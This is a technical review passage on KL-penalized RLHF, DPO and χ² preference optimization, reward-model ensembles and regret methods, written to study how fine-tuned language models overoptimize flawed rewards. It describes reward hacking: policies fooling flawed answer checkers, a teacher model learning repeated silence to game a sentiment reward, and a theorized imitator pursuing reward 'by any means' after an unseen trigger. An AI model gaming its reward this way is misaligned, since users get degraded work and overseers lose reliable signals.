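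### Overoptimization without a reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) has the same theoretical optimum as KL-penalized training, so it should give the same protection. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of summaries, using seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones for 256 posts.

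As KL increased, the win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. Models with a weak KL constraint often did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The 1B model got worse almost immediately, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. In a separate toy problem with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, all three methods moved a lot of probability to sequences that were not in the training data.

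This can happen because DPO's loss only involves responses in the preference data. Suppose the reference policy gives three responses equal probability. One labeler prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody rates the third. Any policy that gives the first two equal probability minimizes the loss, whether it splits all its probability between them or gives nearly all of it to the third. If all three responses are equally good, the KL-penalized optimum is the reference policy, but it has the same DPO loss as those other policies. The equivalence between DPO and the KL-penalized objective depends on data that cover the possible responses, and real preference data cover very few of them.

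### Staying close to an imitator

The reference model is also a source of risk. It usually imitates human writing, and the designer hopes that a policy close to it will behave like the people it learned from. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show why this can fail. Suppose a trusted person never takes a harmful action, but the imitator takes it 1% of the time because its data can't rule the action out. The KL from the person to the imitator is only 0.01 nats. If a trained policy copies the imitator, the KL from the policy to the imitator is zero, but the KL from the policy to the person is infinite. Imitation training makes the KL from the person to the imitator small, but this doesn't limit the KL from the trained policy to the person.

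The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns weight to every computable way the person might behave, with more weight on those with shorter programs. One hypothesis is that the person acts normally until a particular unprecedented event and then pursues the reward by any means. Past data can't count against this hypothesis, because the event has never happened. If describing the event and the plan adds Δ bits to the program, a policy that follows the plan has a KL of at most Δ log 2 nats from the imitator, or about 14 nats for 20 bits. (The paper divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser limit.) More training data help very little, because the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

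Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar weakness in a real language model. A policy based on Mixtral, an open model, played a teacher, and plain Mixtral played the student. The reward was the sentiment of the student's replies, as scored by another model. Under an ordinary KL penalty, the reward outweighed the penalty once the policy found a strategy that scored high enough, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning at all. The researchers therefore imposed a strict limit of 10 or 20 nats on the KL divergence over the whole conversation.

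With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and the teacher's empty messages left room for more replies. Most of the KL came from starting this pattern, and continuing it added very little. The 10-nat policies did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better in 84.7% of comparisons with the 10-nat policies and 88.7% with the 20-nat ones.

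A KL of 10 nats is enough for a policy to switch to behavior with a reference probability of one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence, so the policy was probably further from human behavior than from Mixtral. The result also shows that the penalty can be weak against simple flaws. If the reference probability of near-total silence is about exp(−20), a reward that is 1 too high is enough to make silence common at β = 0.05. The total KL determines whether the policy can switch, so a low average per token doesn't prevent it in a long conversation. When the researchers lengthened the conversations without raising the KL limit, silence was at least as frequent.

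The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was a simple behavior that the reference model didn't rule out, but the researchers didn't show that high-reward strategies are simple in general, and they tested one task with only a few training runs. As a remedy, they propose a pessimistic imitator that gives each action the lowest probability found in any plausible model of the person and asks for help when the models disagree. With high probability, a KL limit relative to that imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the person, but nobody yet knows how to build the imitator at scale.

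### How designers set β

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) adjusted β during training in some of its experiments to keep the KL near a chosen target. With a fixed β, runs with different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. A controller raised β when the policy was too far from the reference and lowered it when the policy was too close. According to Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, the controller multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e, where e is the relative gap between the actual and target KL, limited to ±0.2. Each update can therefore change β by at most 2%.

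Some projects still adjust β during training to keep the KL near a target. *Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, aims for a KL of 0.15 per token and lets β range from 0.001 to 100. The robust set grows in proportion to β, so the largest reward cut it covers could change by a factor of 100,000 during training, even if the KL stays at its target. Adjusting β can also destabilize training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the reward under PPO with adaptive β began to fall midway through training because the policy had moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward.

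Lambert reports that practitioners have since moved to a small fixed β, such as 0.05, or to no penalty. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value when a program checks the answers.

Many recipes for training reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025) excludes it, arguing that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. DAPO raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics competition to 50%, compared with 30% for a standard algorithm, but its breakdown of the improvement doesn't isolate the effect of removing the penalty. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) also got competitive results with plain PPO, a rule-based reward and no KL penalty. These results show that strong performance on such tasks doesn't require a penalty, but they don't show how one would have changed the effect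 of errors in the reward.

Lambert describes the same trend among models that use tools. The GLM-5 team removed the penalty to speed up learning, and Moonshot AI's Kimi recipes don't use one either. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and coworkers found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they chose β = 0. New methods for such agents mostly control the gap between the policy that generated the training samples and the policy being trained, which is a trust region, not a penalty toward π0. However, *Ring-Zero* (2026), a recipe for a trillion-parameter model, keeps a KL penalty toward a frozen reference model in its first stage to stabilize training.

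### When a program checks the answer

Automatic checking weakens the case for the KL penalty because it removes the kind of error the penalty was meant to control. Unlike a learned reward model, a program that compares a final answer with the correct one makes the same comparison however far the policy has moved. A reward of 0 or 1 also limits the size of any error.

Some error remains in the rewards. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately flawed checkers and used an exact checker to measure the true reward of every response. Training against one flawed checker produced a lower true reward than training on exact rewards in every replication, and a second flawed checker lowered it further. Checks that rely on another language model have errors from the start. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that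 GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of stronger judges on only 76–82% of grading decisions, while a better grader agreed on 92%.

With a reward of 0 or 1, the tilting formula multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, exp(1/β). The KL penalty therefore keeps the ratio of wrong to right answers among those accepted the same as in the reference model, at any β above zero. If the reference model answers a question correctly 10% of the time and gives a wrong answer that passes the check 0.001% of the time, only one accepted answer in 10,000 is wrong.

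The same penalty offers almost no protection on a question that the reference model never answers correctly. At β = 0.04, the factor is about 72 billion, so the optimal policy nearly always fools the checker. Limiting this to fewer than half of the policy's answers would require a β above 0.087. The penalty therefore protects much less on the hardest questions than on those the model already tends to answer correctly.

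Without a penalty, all policies whose answers always pass the check score equally well on the objective, even if the answers are wrong. The objective also no longer refers to the original model, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. The result then depends on how training generalizes from one question to another. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty could either make wrong answers a smaller share of accepted answers than in the reference model or let them replace correct answers entirely, depending on the setup. In a case where training was already reducing wrong but accepted answers, raising β to 0.3 removed that benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. A penalty toward the reference model helps only if that model's mixture of accepted answers is better than the one training would otherwise reach. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026)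 similarly concludes that the penalty limits how much the policy changes, but not in which direction.

### Stability, diversity and forgetting

A KL penalty can improve a model for reasons unrelated to reward error, and many recent comparisons measure those other effects. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write GPU code, added a penalty with β = 0.001 because the model had started to produce repetitive nonsense. The reward then stopped improving, and strictly limiting the size of each gradient worked better.

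The penalty was more useful in *ReToolSQL* (2026), where a model learned to write database queries. One run used no penalty. The other started with β = 0.005, reduced it to 0.001 after 40 steps and removed it after 80. The second run's accuracy was about 2% better. Without a penalty, the policy's entropy collapsed within 40 steps and accuracy stalled, while the early penalty kept the model's answers varied for about twice as long. Since the penalty was gone by the end of training, it probably helped by keeping the model exploring.

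More diversity can also come with lower accuracy. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) trained a model on mathematics with three strengths of KL penalty, then tested it on skills including coding. The weaker penalties gave higher accuracy, but the strongest gave the best coverage, which is how many problems the model solves in at least one of several attempts.

Forgetting is the loss of old skills while a model learns new ones. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the KL between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much a model forgets. Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model even without a penalty. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes its low rate of forgetting to training on the model's own responses, not to KL regularization. Where a penalty does help limit forgetting, the best form may differ from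 the one that protects against wrong rewards. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) preserves the model's distribution over its correct answers only. This requires knowing which answers are correct, which the reward model can get wrong in preference fine-tuning.

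## Fine-tuning methods that model reward error explicitly

A KL penalty treats a given departure from the reference model the same way whether or not the reward model is reliable there. Some methods instead assume something about the reward error, such as its variance or a set of reward functions that could each be the true one, and derive the penalty from that assumption.

### A penalty based on the error's variance

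Suppose we know only that the error has a variance of s² over the reference model's responses. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how far the ratio π/π0 strays from 1:

χ²(π‖π0) = Σ_y π0(y) (π(y)/π0(y) − 1)²

Let ē be the average error under π0. Moving from π0 to π changes the average error by

E_π[e] − ē = Σ_y π0(y) (π(y)/π0(y) − 1)(e(y) − ē).

Subtracting ē inside the sum makes no difference, because the ratio minus 1 averages zero under π0. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. Therefore

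E_π[e] − ē ≤ s √χ²(π‖π0).

The true reward rises by at least the rise in the proxy reward minus s√χ². This bound needs only a finite variance of e under π0, whereas the KL guarantee is useless unless E_π0[exp(e/β)] is finite. Tang and colleagues' bound uses the same inequality.

The two sides are equal when e − ē is proportional to π/π0 − 1, so for every policy, subtracting s√χ² gives the exact worst case over all errors with mean zero and variance at most s² under π0. As with the KL penalty, this robust set is the same for every policy, but its shape is different. For a response with a reference probability of one in 100,000 and β = s = 0.5, the KL adversary can cut the reward by at most 5.76 and the χ² adversary by at most 158.

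That difference matters when flaws are rare. Suppose all responses are equally good, but the reward model overrates one in 100,000 by 10, as in the earlier example. The KL-penalized policy with β = 0.5 gives the flawed response 99.98% of the time. The error's standard deviation is only 0.0316, but a penalty of 0.0316√χ² exactly cancels the proxy reward gained by giving that response more often. In the earlier example with tail t^−3, the two policies raised the proxy reward by about 15 with almost no KL. With the correct s of 0.87, their χ² penalties are 274 and 8,660.

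The same strength can also keep a policy from adopting good responses that are rare under the reference policy. With s = 0.5, a policy wouldn't adopt an excellent response with a reference probability of one in 100,000 unless it scored 158 higher than the others. The limit is also very loose for well-behaved errors. In the first Gaussian example it equals Tang and colleagues' 54.6, while the best KL limit is 2.83. The designer also has to know s, and an estimate from 10,000 sampled responses would usually be too low, because the sample has a 90% chance of missing the one-in-100,000 flaw.

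### χ² preference optimization

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) replaces s√χ² with (β/2)χ², the α = 2 penalty from the comparison of divergences. Under the optimal policy, π/π0 rises linearly with the reward instead of exponentially, as it does under the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the χ² penalty limits the ratio to 11, while the KL penalty allows it to reach 22,026.

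A pure χ² penalty can set a probability to exactly zero, which invalidates the derivation of DPO. Huang and colleagues therefore keep the KL penalty and add the χ² penalty to it. Their algorithm, χPO, is DPO with log(π/π0) replaced by π/π0 + log(π/π0).

A simplified version of their main example has four possible responses and 100 human comparisons:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward |
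| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare good | 0.5% | 1 | 0 |
| Rare bad | 0.5% | 0 | 1 |
| Common bad | 49% | 0 | 0 |

There is about a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the comparisons, in which case the data can't show which one is good and the learned reward may rank the bad one higher. With β = 0.1, the KL-penalized policy gives the rare bad response 60% of the time and earns a true reward of 0.20, less than the reference model's 0.255. The policy with both penalties gives that response 3% of the time and earns 0.47. Part of the difference arises because two penalties are stronger than one, but even with the best β, about 0.22, the policy with the KL penalty alone earns 0.42.

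The general guarantee compares χPO's policy with any other policy π*. With n comparisons and a suitable β, the shortfall in true reward is at most proportional to

√((1 + χ²(π*‖π0))/n).

χPO therefore does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well. The corresponding result for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. However, χPO's guarantee assumes that the model can represent the ideal policy and that the compared responses come from the reference model. The best β depends on unknown quantities. The bound also contains a factor of exp(2R), where R is the range of the true reward, and this is already about 22,000 when R = 5.

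Huang and colleagues tested both algorithms on summarization with Pythia 1B. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the win rates are averages over three random seeds:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

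At the standard setting in the first row, the difference is within the noise, but a weak penalty or a long training run harms χPO much less. χPO also stayed much closer to the reference model at the same β, so these comparisons don't show that it would perform better at equal KL.

### Correlated proxies

Designers may find it easier to judge how well a proxy tracks the true reward than to estimate the variance of its error. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of ρ over the states and actions the reference policy visits. They call it reward hacking when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy.

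Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − ρ². Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the remainder gives

rise in true reward ≥ (g − √(1 − ρ²) √χ²)/ρ,

where g is the rise in the proxy reward. If ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the policy is sure to improve when g is above 0.6.

This formula gives a lower limit, not the exact worst case. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the exact worst case over all true rewards with the given correlation:

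ρg − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − g²)

The two formulas turn positive at the same g, but above that point the exact one gives a larger guaranteed improvement. With ρ = 0.8 and χ² = g = 1, it guarantees a rise of 0.8 standard deviations instead of 0.5. In five environments, Liu and colleagues found that training on this objective gave better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Average returns were also higher and steadier over a wide range of correlations, which is the more useful finding because Liu and colleagues' method optimizes worst-case returns.

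The last term vanishes when g = √χ², which happens if π/π0 increases linearly with the proxy reward. The (β/2)χ² penalty produces such a policy if β is at least the gap between the average proxy reward and the lowest one. The true reward then rises by exactly the covariance of the two rewards divided by β. (This calculation is not in these papers.) The KL penalty gives the same formula when the rewards are jointly normal, but here it holds for any distribution with finite variance, and a designer could estimate the covariance from ordinary responses. However, β has to be large. If the lowest proxy reward is three standard deviations below the average, the proxy reward can rise by at most a third of a standard deviation before the formula stops being exact.

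In problems with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the divergence to occupancy measures. Their assumption then covers some errors that affect whole states, which a KL penalty on actions does not. The experiments suggest that this matters more than the choice between χ² and KL. In a simulation of insulin dosing, where a slightly lower dose at each step eventually moves a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, the true rewards in thousands were:

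| Penalty | True reward |
| --- | --- |
| Reference policy, no training | −72.6 |
| KL on actions | −73.4 |
| χ² on actions | −74.8 |
| KL on occupancy | −48.9 |
| χ² on occupancy | −47.6 |

For a language model that writes a single response, penalties on actions and on occupancy are the same. Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a small one as the proxy. The median true reward over five seeds was 16.37 for the reference model, 9.16 with no penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a χ² penalty. The standard deviation across KL runs was 0.27, so the KL and χ² results are hard to tell apart.

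The occupancy penalty also requires training a second network to estimate the divergence. The guarantee does not cover policies that visit states the reference policy never visits, and Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that raising the lower limit above zero may be impossible.

### The multiplier criterion applied to rewards

Variance and correlation describe the error over all responses together. A designer may also know that a reward model is surer of some responses than of others. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* replaces the single score with a probability distribution p over the possible rewards for each response, and then applies Hansen and Sargent's criterion to it. This gives each response an adjusted reward of

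−θ log E_p[exp(−r/θ)],

which equals μ − σ²/(2θ) if p is normal with mean μ and variance σ². The policy then trains on the adjusted rewards with the usual KL penalty.

The paper sets θ equal to the policy's β for simplicity, although the two have separate roles.

Suppose that two responses have the same mean score of 0, that one has a variance of 0 and the other a variance of 1, and that the reference model gives each half the time. A KL penalty on its own sees only the means and leaves the policy at 50/50. Nature's distortion changes this:

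| β | θ | Adjusted reward of the uncertain response | Share of the certain response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Infinite | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 62.2% |
| 1 | 0.25 | −2 | 88.1% |
| 0.25 | 1 | −0.5 | 88.1% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −2 | 99.97% |

The last row shows the problem with tying θ to β. A designer who lowers β because the reward model has improved also lowers θ, which means assuming the reward model is less trustworthy.

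Randomizing gives no protection here either, because nature distorts each response's reward separately. The paper also derives a version with the opposite sign by treating control as inference. In that version, a normally distributed reward is adjusted to μ + σ²/(2β), which favors responses with uncertain rewards.

### Ensembles of reward models

A standard reward model gives a single score rather than a distribution, and the usual remedy is an ensemble of reward models trained separately on the same task. In 2024 Thomas Coste and coworkers proposed combining the scores by taking their mean, taking their minimum, or subtracting a multiple of their variance from the mean. *A Unifying Lens* derives all three rules from the multiplier formula. As θ goes to infinity, nature can't change the distribution, so the adjusted reward is the mean. As θ goes to zero, nature puts all the probability on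 the lowest score, so the adjusted reward is the minimum. For values of θ in between, the variance rule is exact if the scores are normally distributed and approximate otherwise.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4, the minimum is −1 and the variance is 1.44.

| θ | Multiplier value | Mean minus variance/(2θ) |
| --- | --- | --- |
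| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −1.48 |

In the last row, the variance rule gives a lower reward than any of the ten models. *A Unifying Lens* still recommends it as the default, because small ensembles are too noisy for the exact formula. Even the variance is hard to estimate from a few models, and its typical relative error with five is 71%. Another option is a Bayesian last layer, which treats only the reward model's final weights as uncertain and produces a normal distribution from a single run of the network.

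An ensemble's more serious weakness is that its members can share an error. If every reward model overrates padded answers and their scores agree, the variance is close to zero and the adjusted reward is as wrong as the mean. Jacob Eisenstein and coworkers reported in 2024 that ensemble members do share such errors. According to *A Unifying Lens*, they also reported that the minimum can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike. Ensembles also take considerable compute, since every member must score each response.

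### The worst of several reward models

A pessimistic method can also compare whole policies under each candidate reward model, instead of adjusting the reward of each response. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, maximize

min over r in S of { E_π[r] − E_π0[r] } − β KL(π‖π0),

where S is a set of plausible reward models. Subtracting E_π0[r] removes any constant difference between the models' scores. If S is too small, it may contain no good approximation to the true reward. If it is too large, some member will object to every change and the best policy is the reference model.

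The same idea gives an adversarial reading of supervised training. For a reward function r, let π_r be the optimal KL-penalized policy. By the tilting formula, its advantage over the reference model, less the KL penalty, is

β log E_π0[exp(r/β)] − E_π0[r] = β KL(π0‖π_r).

To make this advantage small, an adversary therefore looks for a reward function with a small KL(π0‖π_r). Because the reference policy comes first, the divergence is large when π_r rarely gives responses that the reference model often gives. Apart from a constant, the divergence equals −E_π0[log π_r], the loss in ordinary supervised training on the reference model's responses.

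When several reward functions fit the preference data about equally well, adding this loss to DPO therefore selects one under which the policy gains little. Zhihan Liu and coworkers proposed the combination in *Provably mitigating overoptimization in RLHF* (2024), whose subtitle describes the supervised loss as "implicitly an adversarial regularizer". The method adds little computation because it needs only one extra term in the loss and no second reward model.

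However, Huang and colleagues prove that the combination can fail unless the set of policies is convex, a condition that language models don't meet. In their four-response example, the two possible reward functions fit the data equally well and give the same supervised loss, so the extra term doesn't favor either one. The average of the two would be safe, but it isn't in the set of policies.

The theorem that Fisch and colleagues use to justify their method has the same gap. It states that, for a finite set of reward models r, the best pessimistic policy is whichever optimal policy π_r is closest to the reference policy. Suppose that β = 1, the reference policy is 50/50 between two responses, and one reward model scores them 1 and 0 while the other scores them 0 and 1. The optimal policy for each reward model has a worst-case value of −0.342, but the reference policy has a worst-case value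 of 0. The theorem holds if the set also contains every weighted average of its reward models.

The practical method is distillation, which trains the policy so that, for any two responses, the difference in β log(π/π0) matches the difference in reward scores. The pessimistic version fits the policy to whichever reward model in the set it matches best, and adds the supervised-style penalty.

Fisch and colleagues tested this on summarization, using a reward model as the true reward. They built training sets of 30,000 comparisons, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. When the shorter summary won at least half the time, every distillation method beat DPO, and distilling an ensemble of five reward models generally worked best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best. DPO with the penalty but without distillation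 did no better than distillation, so pessimism alone can't explain the gains.

The ensemble worked because Fisch and colleagues trained its members on data with different length biases, and the policy often matched a member whose bias was opposite to that of the policy's own training data. An ensemble of successive checkpoints of one reward model gave no improvement, so the designer has to guess which error to vary. These experiments cover only one dataset and one kind of bias.

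### Regret instead of reward

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues for minimizing worst-case regret instead of maximizing worst-case reward. Regret is the gap between the policy's reward and the best policy's reward under the same reward function. An adversary can shift the distribution of possible rewards by a limited Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. In the version the algorithm uses, the adversary can change the average rewards for a prompt by a total of at most δ.

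With scores of 2 and 1 and δ = 1.5, the three obvious policies compare as follows:

| Share of the better response | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 83.3% | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 |

Maximizing the worst-case reward splits probability equally between the two responses, because the adversary lowers the reward of whichever response the policy favors. The regret adversary can do the most harm by raising the reward of a response to which the policy gives little probability, and the best policy against it puts 83.3% on the higher-scoring response. In general, if each response's value is its score minus δ times its probability, the optimal policy spreads probability until the highest values are equal, unless it needs only the top response.

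The algorithm adds a bonus to the reward of sampled responses that score high but have low probability under the current policy. This adds negligible computation. The limit δ grows with the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, on the reasoning that reward errors get worse as the policy moves away.

In the main experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained against one reward model while a larger one served as the true reward. Averaged over five seeds, the highest true rewards were:

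| Method | Highest true reward |
| --- | --- |
| Regret method | 1.43 |
| GRPO, a standard algorithm | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance penalty | 1.00 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |

A simpler variant that gives the whole bonus to one response in each sampled group reached only 1.17. Both ensembles did worse than making no correction for reward error, though Coste and coworkers had found that pessimistic ensembles reduce reward hacking.

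The experiment doesn't test the paper's objection that KL control limits the damage without repairing the proxy, because none of the compared runs used an explicit KL penalty. The regret method doesn't correct the reward model either. Its only new information about which responses people prefer comes from using the larger reward model to choose δ and other settings, and real designers would need human ratings to make those choices.

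The theory also protects less against overrated responses than its name suggests. As δ grows, the optimal policy approaches a uniform distribution over all possible responses, most of which are gibberish, whereas a strong KL penalty returns the policy to the reference model. The bonus can go to a rare response that scores well only because of a flaw in the proxy. The regret policy provably earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case policy, but the theorem assumes that the proxy ranks every response correctly. If it did, always giving the top-scoring response would be best, and neither kind of caution would be needed.

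## Rival explanations of the KL penalty, and the objection that every policy has an adversary

The case for the KL penalty as a form of caution starts with a penalty that designers already use, not with an assumption about reward error. It has three steps:

1. The KL-penalized policy solves a worst-case problem in which an adversary changes the rewards.
2. The changes open to that adversary resemble the errors that real reward models make.
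3. The penalty is therefore a form of caution about reward error, and this justifies using it.

The theorems prove only the first statement. They take a reward, a reference policy and a β, and contain no information about how reward models go wrong. Husain and colleagues point out that the choice of regularizer sets the adversary's budget, so the robust set comes from the penalty and not from evidence about errors. Brekelmans and colleagues come close to the full inference when they suggest that an agent may translate uncertainty about its reward into regularization, and mention learning from human preferences as an application. That works only if the uncertainty has roughly the same shape as the robust set. The same penalty also has other explanations, some of which don't involve reward error.

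### Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from a problem that would exist even with a perfect reward. A language model that maximizes expected reward alone ends up producing only its highest-scoring text. They call this distribution collapse, and argue that nobody would want such a model even if that text really were the best one. (They concede that the argument is weaker for tasks such as translation, where a user may want only the best output.)

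One rival explanation treats fine-tuning as Bayesian inference, with π0 as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Multiplying the two and renormalizing gives the posterior, which is exactly the KL-penalized optimum. Training with the penalty therefore searches for the distribution closest to that posterior. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same account for rewards from human preferences and from automatic checks. It calls the evidence term a pseudo-likelihood, which is apt because exp(r/β) need not be the probability of any actual observation.

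Korbak and colleagues conclude, mainly by comparing methods, that the KL penalty works because it gives the model a whole distribution to match. Reinforcement learning without a KL term makes language models degenerate. Generative Distributional Control, which minimizes a different divergence from a target distribution and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to KL-penalized training. On this account, the penalty doesn't correct reward errors, because a wrong reward produces a wrong posterior and better inference only brings the model closer to it.

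It is less clear why a designer should want the posterior. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) object in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* that directly maximizing the probability of success leads to risk-seeking behavior, and that inference methods avoid this only by maximizing a lower bound.

A related problem is that conditioning on success does not give the policy most likely to succeed. In the two-action example with rewards of 1 and 0, suppose an action with reward r succeeds with probability exp((r − 1)/β). With β = 1, the better action always succeeds and the other succeeds 36.8% of the time. If an agent following the 50/50 reference policy succeeds, Bayes' rule gives a 73.1% probability that it took the better action, which matches the KL-penalized policy. But an agent that follows this posterior succeeds only 83.0% of the time, while one that always takes the better action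 succeeds every time. The posterior is a sensible target if the designer wants varied responses, but not if success is the only goal.

### Limited information processing

In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) introduce agents that trade the quality of a decision against the effort of reaching it. Their example is an antelope that would be eaten if it considered every escape route before choosing one. Ortega and Braun assume that the effort of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on the probability p of what remains, that it rises as p falls, and that the efforts of successive steps add up. The effort f then satisfies f(pq) = f(p) + f(q), so it must have the form −β log p for some positive β. Similarly, squeezing a gas molecule into a fraction p of its box at constant temperature takes work proportional to −log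 p.

Ortega and Braun derive the objective, expected utility minus β KL(π‖π0), from the resources an agent uses to process information. Here π0 is the agent's behavior before it deliberates, and β is the penalty per unit of information. An agent with more time or computing power has a lower β.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the effort of deliberation with a search. The agent draws candidates at random from π0 until it accepts one. If it accepts each candidate with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, its choices follow the KL-penalized policy exactly. In the two-action example, it examines 1.46 candidates on average.

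The logarithm of that average is 0.380, and the reward adversary cuts the better action's reward by the same amount. In the Bayesian version, 0.380 is minus the log of the reference policy's 68.4% chance of success. All three numbers equal the gap between the highest reward and the soft value, 1 − 0.620. We therefore can't tell from the formula whether a designer is guarding against an adversary, updating on evidence or accounting for the effort of a search.

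The search account fits fine-tuning less well than it fits the antelope. As Ortega and Lee explain, the agent in this theory tries to maximize ordinary expected utility and runs out of resources. The penalty appears only in an outside observer's description of the result. The designer of a language model adds the penalty on purpose, and computing it takes extra work because the reference model must also score every response. The theory better describes an unpenalized training run that stops early, which under ideal conditions produces the same policy as penalized training.

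### Reliable learning signals

A KL penalty may also help by keeping the policy where the reward model and the training algorithm work well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives this explanation and adds that the reference policy encodes fluency and information about which responses are reasonable. Tang and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the policy moves into regions where the reward model is less reliable, and further optimization amplifies the errors there.

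Unlike the Bayesian and search accounts, this one concerns reward error, so it could support the claim that the robust set describes real errors. But that support depends on how closely the reference policy's usual responses resemble the reward model's training data.

Stable training is a separate benefit. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that KL regularization can stabilize training when many of the samples come from an outdated version of the policy, as happens when generation and training run in parallel. It also found that some common estimators of the penalty produce biased gradients, which can make training unstable or make it collapse. The intended objective is the same whichever estimator is used, so a theorem about its optimum can't explain the difference in stability.

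*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) gives several reasons for the penalty at once: stabilizing results, preserving fluency and reducing reward hacking. These reasons are compatible, but the explanations differ about what should lead a designer to change β:

| Explanation | What π0 represents | A reason to lower β |
| --- | --- | --- |
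| Caution about reward error | The weights in the adversary's constraint | Smaller reward errors |
| Bayesian updating | The prior | Stronger evidence |
| Limited information processing | Behavior before deliberation | More time or computing power |
| Reliable learning signals | Responses on which training works well | Preference data on the new policy's responses |

### Every policy has an adversary

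A more basic objection is that the adversarial interpretation is trivial. Any policy π that gives every action some probability is the KL-penalized optimum for the reward r(a) = β log(π(a)/π0(a)), by the tilting formula, so it is also the best policy against the corresponding adversary. This is true even of bad policies. Suppose the true rewards are 2 and 1, the reference policy is 50/50 and β = 1. A policy that takes the worse action 90% of the time is optimal if we replace the rewards with −1.609 and 0.588. Ortega and Lee acknowledge that one can always construct an objective that a given policy optimizes.

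The same policy can also have different adversaries, so we can't tell from the policy alone which errors it guards against. Take a policy that chooses the first action 73.1% of the time. With a 50/50 reference policy, its adversary cuts the first action's reward by 0.380. If the reference policy instead chooses the first action 90% of the time, the policy chooses it less often than the reference does, so the adversary raises that action's reward by 0.208 and cuts the second's by 0.989. Brekelmans and colleagues note that the adversary also changes with β and the choice of divergence.

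Eysenbach and Levine go further in Theorem B.4 of their 2019 paper, where they state that for any set of reward functions, there is some reward whose MaxEnt policy has the best worst-case performance over the set. They prove this by solving the worst-case problem for a policy π* and setting the reward to log π*.

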